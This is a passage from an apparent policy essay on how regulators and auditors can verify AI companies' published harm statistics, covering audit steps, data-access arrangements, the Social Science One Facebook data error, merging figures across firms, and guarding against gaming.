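An auditor should settle the target quantity, the tests and the criteria for passing before seeing any results, because discrepancies are easy to explain away afterwards. For the invented log, the audit could run as follows:

1. Reproduce the figure. The developer freezes a copy of the log, the labels and the code, and the auditor recalculates the published numbers. The 1,500 flags in a million conversations should match exactly. If the auditor reruns the classifier, a few labels may change, since language models don't always repeat their answers.
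2. Redraw the sample. The auditor draws a new million conversations from the full traffic and runs the same classifier. Two random samples should give flagged shares within about 0.011 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A new share of 0.18% would suggest that the original sample was not random.
3. Relabel blind. The auditor's readers label 300 new flagged conversations and 3,000 new unflagged ones, mixed together, without seeing any earlier labels. If they confirm 160 of the flagged ones where the developer's reader confirmed 180, the gap of seven percentage points is within the margin of about eight for two samples of this size. They should also relabel some of the developer's own records, to find out whether the two teams apply the definition differently.
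4. Test the exclusions. The auditor counts the records that each step removed, compares the totals with a separate source such as billing records, and reads a sample of the excluded conversations where the law allows it. The auditor can also hold conversations from test accounts and check that they reach the log. If all 300 arrive, the rule of three puts the loss rate for accounts like those below 1%.
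5. Rerun the analysis with other reasonable choices, such as a different week, a stricter definition or two readers instead of one.
6. Compare the results with the published range. They don't have to equal the developer's estimate, but they should fall inside the range or differ for a reason that the statement discloses.

An auditor who stopped after the first step would approve a published rate of 0.15% for an event that occurs in 0.10% of conversations, because the arithmetic is correct. The third step exposes this error.

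One result outside a 95% range proves little. But if a regulator audits 20 independent figures whose ranges really do have 95% coverage, the chance that five or more true values fall outside their ranges is about 0.3%. Sampling error in the audit makes it somewhat more likely to find that many outside, so the regulator should allow for this error before drawing conclusions about the industry.

The DSA already requires yearly independent audits of the largest services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 21 platforms and two search engines. These audits assess whether a company meets its legal obligations, which don't include publishing an uncertainty interval, so a company can pass without publishing one.

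### Checking the data without taking a copy

Auditors rarely need to take the data away. Each of the usual alternatives supports some of the six steps and leaves something unverified.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access on the company's premises | Read and relabel records | Whether the company left records out of the copy |
| The auditor's code, run by the company | Recalculate the figure and try other choices | Whether the company ran the code unchanged on the real data, and whether the labels are right |
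| A server that returns noisy answers | Run a limited number of analyses with a privacy guarantee | Completeness, single labels, and rare events in small groups |
| A digital fingerprint of the log, published in advance | Confirm that nobody has altered the log since | Whether the log was complete and correct at the start |

Evans and colleagues propose a noisy server, which holds the data, runs the analyses researchers send it and returns differentially private results. The server limits the number of runs, because averaging the answers to 100 repeats of a query would cut the noise to a tenth. Evans and colleagues also warn that determined attackers can often defeat secure rooms and restricted viewing. On-site reading therefore suits a few auditors bound to secrecy better than a large community of researchers.

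These arrangements work better together. The developer could publish the fingerprint first and then let the auditor choose the random numbers that select the sample, so that the developer can't prepare a favourable one. The auditor's code could do the recalculation, and people would read only the few thousand records that need human judgement. Only outside information, such as the test accounts or an independent total, can show that the log was complete to begin with.

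### The Social Science One error

Social Science One was founded in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook data. According to its leaders, King and Persily, its main dataset contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook from January 2017 to July 2019. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) describes how the dataset broke down views and interactions by month, country, age and gender, and in the United States also by a score for the political pages a person followed. Facebook protected the figures with differential privacy.

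The New York Times reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) that the data left out about half of Facebook's American users. It covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings, and researchers had used it for two years. This kind of error can easily happen when an analyst breaks a table down by some attribute and the software drops everyone with no value for that attribute.

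Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the problem when he compared the dataset with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook published in August 2021 and the numbers didn't match. In September Facebook admitted the error and apologised on a call with about three dozen researchers, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. The error didn't affect data from other countries. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a note to their published paper saying it described only the half of American users who had a political score.

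Researchers could not detect the missing users from the stated noise levels, which describe only the difference between a published number and the number calculated from the included records. Suppose Americans clicked on a link 10,000 times, half of the clicks came from the missing users, and the noise had a standard deviation of 40. A researcher would see about 5,000 clicks, with a correct margin of ±78 for the privacy noise. A dataset that omits half the population can still fully satisfy differential privacy. Triedman and colleagues point out that the researchers were experts at handling uncertainty but had no way to verify that the data were complete.

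Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, repeated their analysis with the corrected data. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. In a representative sample of internet users, the share was 2.5%. They attribute the remaining gap to a documented rule that left out web addresses with fewer than 100 public shares. The rule thus distorted this figure more than the hidden error did, but researchers could study its effect from the start.

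Giglietto's check was possible only because Facebook had published a second, overlapping set of figures. A regulator could make such checks routine by requiring companies to report a few totals from a separate system, such as the number of distinct accounts in the data and the number in the whole product. In Facebook's case, the first total would have been about half the second.

### What a regulator can estimate without company data

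A regulator without access to confidential data can still combine public sources, as Mengesha and colleagues did to estimate the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. Incident databases supply a minimum. For 2025, one database gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025 harms, which depends on two composite entries. Another held three individual cases, with a combined harm count of four, after the researchers removed duplicates and composites. Their main estimate of 4 million conversations is about 36 times the upper end of the first database's range and 400 times the lower end.

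The framework relies more on trends than on levels. It estimates harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) in two periods and sorts the result into categories such as "escalating", where harm per exposure is rising, and "mitigating", where exposure is rising but harm per exposure is not. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, so the framework classifies the trend as "mitigating" even though total harm grew.

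A constant measurement error would cancel out of such a trend, but Mengesha and colleagues had to judge the uncertainty themselves. They assumed that each exposure estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 and each harm estimate by a factor of two, which puts the 2025 harm total between 2 and 8 million. Their simulation gave a 59% chance of mitigating, a 10% chance of escalating and a 32% chance of no clear result. A direct calculation from the same factors puts the chance of mitigating at about 82%, so these percentages deserve little weight.

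The estimate also relies on OpenAI's published figures. Without them, a regulator would be left with the incident databases and surveys of the public. One survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite found that 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. Surveys can measure how many people seek help from a chatbot, but they measure how it replied much less reliably. The framework may be most useful for identifying the few numbers a regulator should demand. For this estimate, each large company's yearly count of relevant conversations would replace most of the assumptions.

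### Merging figures from several firms

A regulator that collects and publishes figures from several companies has the same duty to report uncertainty as any other publisher of statistics. It should add figures only if they measure the same target quantity. Under SB 243, California will receive referral counts from companies that use different classifiers and thresholds, and one person who uses three chatbots may appear in all three counts. The sum will be a valid count of referrals but not of people in distress.

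A merged rate can also move in the opposite direction from every firm's rate. Suppose firm A has 80% of all conversations and a rate of 0.10%, while firm B has 20% and a rate of 0.30%. The merged rate is 0.14%. A year later both firms have cut their rates by a tenth, but B now has half of all conversations, so the merged rate rises to 0.18%. The regulator should also publish the rate with each firm's share of conversations held constant, which would show the 10% fall.

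Auditors should also check whether firms share sources of error, because shared errors do not average out when results are merged. If two firms of equal size each have a margin of ±0.02 percentage points and their errors are independent, the merged margin is ±0.014 points. If both firms use the same language model as a classifier and it makes the same mistakes on both logs, the margin stays at ±0.02 points.

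Merging firms' counts into a total doesn't always protect commercial secrets. If the total covers two firms, each can subtract its own count to get the other's. With three, one firm may still be able to estimate another's count closely. If they report 900, 90 and 10 incidents, the second can subtract its 90 from the total of 1,000 and learn that the largest has at most 910, which is about 1% too high. Statistical agencies therefore withhold totals that one firm dominates. California will have this problem from 2027, when it starts to publish yearly anonymised summaries of SB 53 incident reports from a small number of developers.

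Withholding small counts biases totals that readers add up themselves. A regulator that does this should use different symbols for a true zero, a withheld count and a firm that didn't report. It also needs to check what the companies have published, because a reader could subtract two firms' own figures from the official total to find a third's.

### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

The labelling in this audit is a small amount of work for a large company. Reading 3,300 conversations at two minutes each takes 110 hours, a second reader doubles that, and 3,000 excluded conversations add another 100, for a total of 320 hours, or about eight weeks of work for one person. The loss of privacy is a bigger concern, because strangers read about 6,000 private conversations. A regulator should therefore reserve full audits for figures that affect important decisions and pick other figures to audit at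 random. Small firms need lighter rules, and the DSA already exempts most of them from its reporting requirements.

Companies can game any single number. They can raise recall by testing on obvious cases, cut referrals by raising the threshold for a flag, and narrow a range by leaving out sources of error. A rule that rewarded narrow ranges would encourage companies to leave out those sources, a problem that forecasters avoid by using an interval score. For a 95% range, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside, and lower is better. If an audit puts a rate at 0.10%, a published range of 0.142% to 0.158% scores 1.70, while 0.06% to 0.32% scores 0.26. A useless range of 0% to 100% scores 100. The audited rate is itself only an estimate, so the score is better for comparing companies over many figures than for fining a company over one.

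Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold ranges and overall error rates. Even user totals are less secret than companies suggest, since EU rules have led OpenAI to publish one for ChatGPT search (159.1 million). The greater danger is that a company could call an embarrassing error rate a trade secret. A regulator can guard against this by reading the unredacted version.

The EU could start with the easiest improvement, which is to add template fields for the four counts, the number of human labels and the limits of the range. Companies need the counts anyway to calculate precision and recall. Publishing the range would give auditors a specific claim to test.
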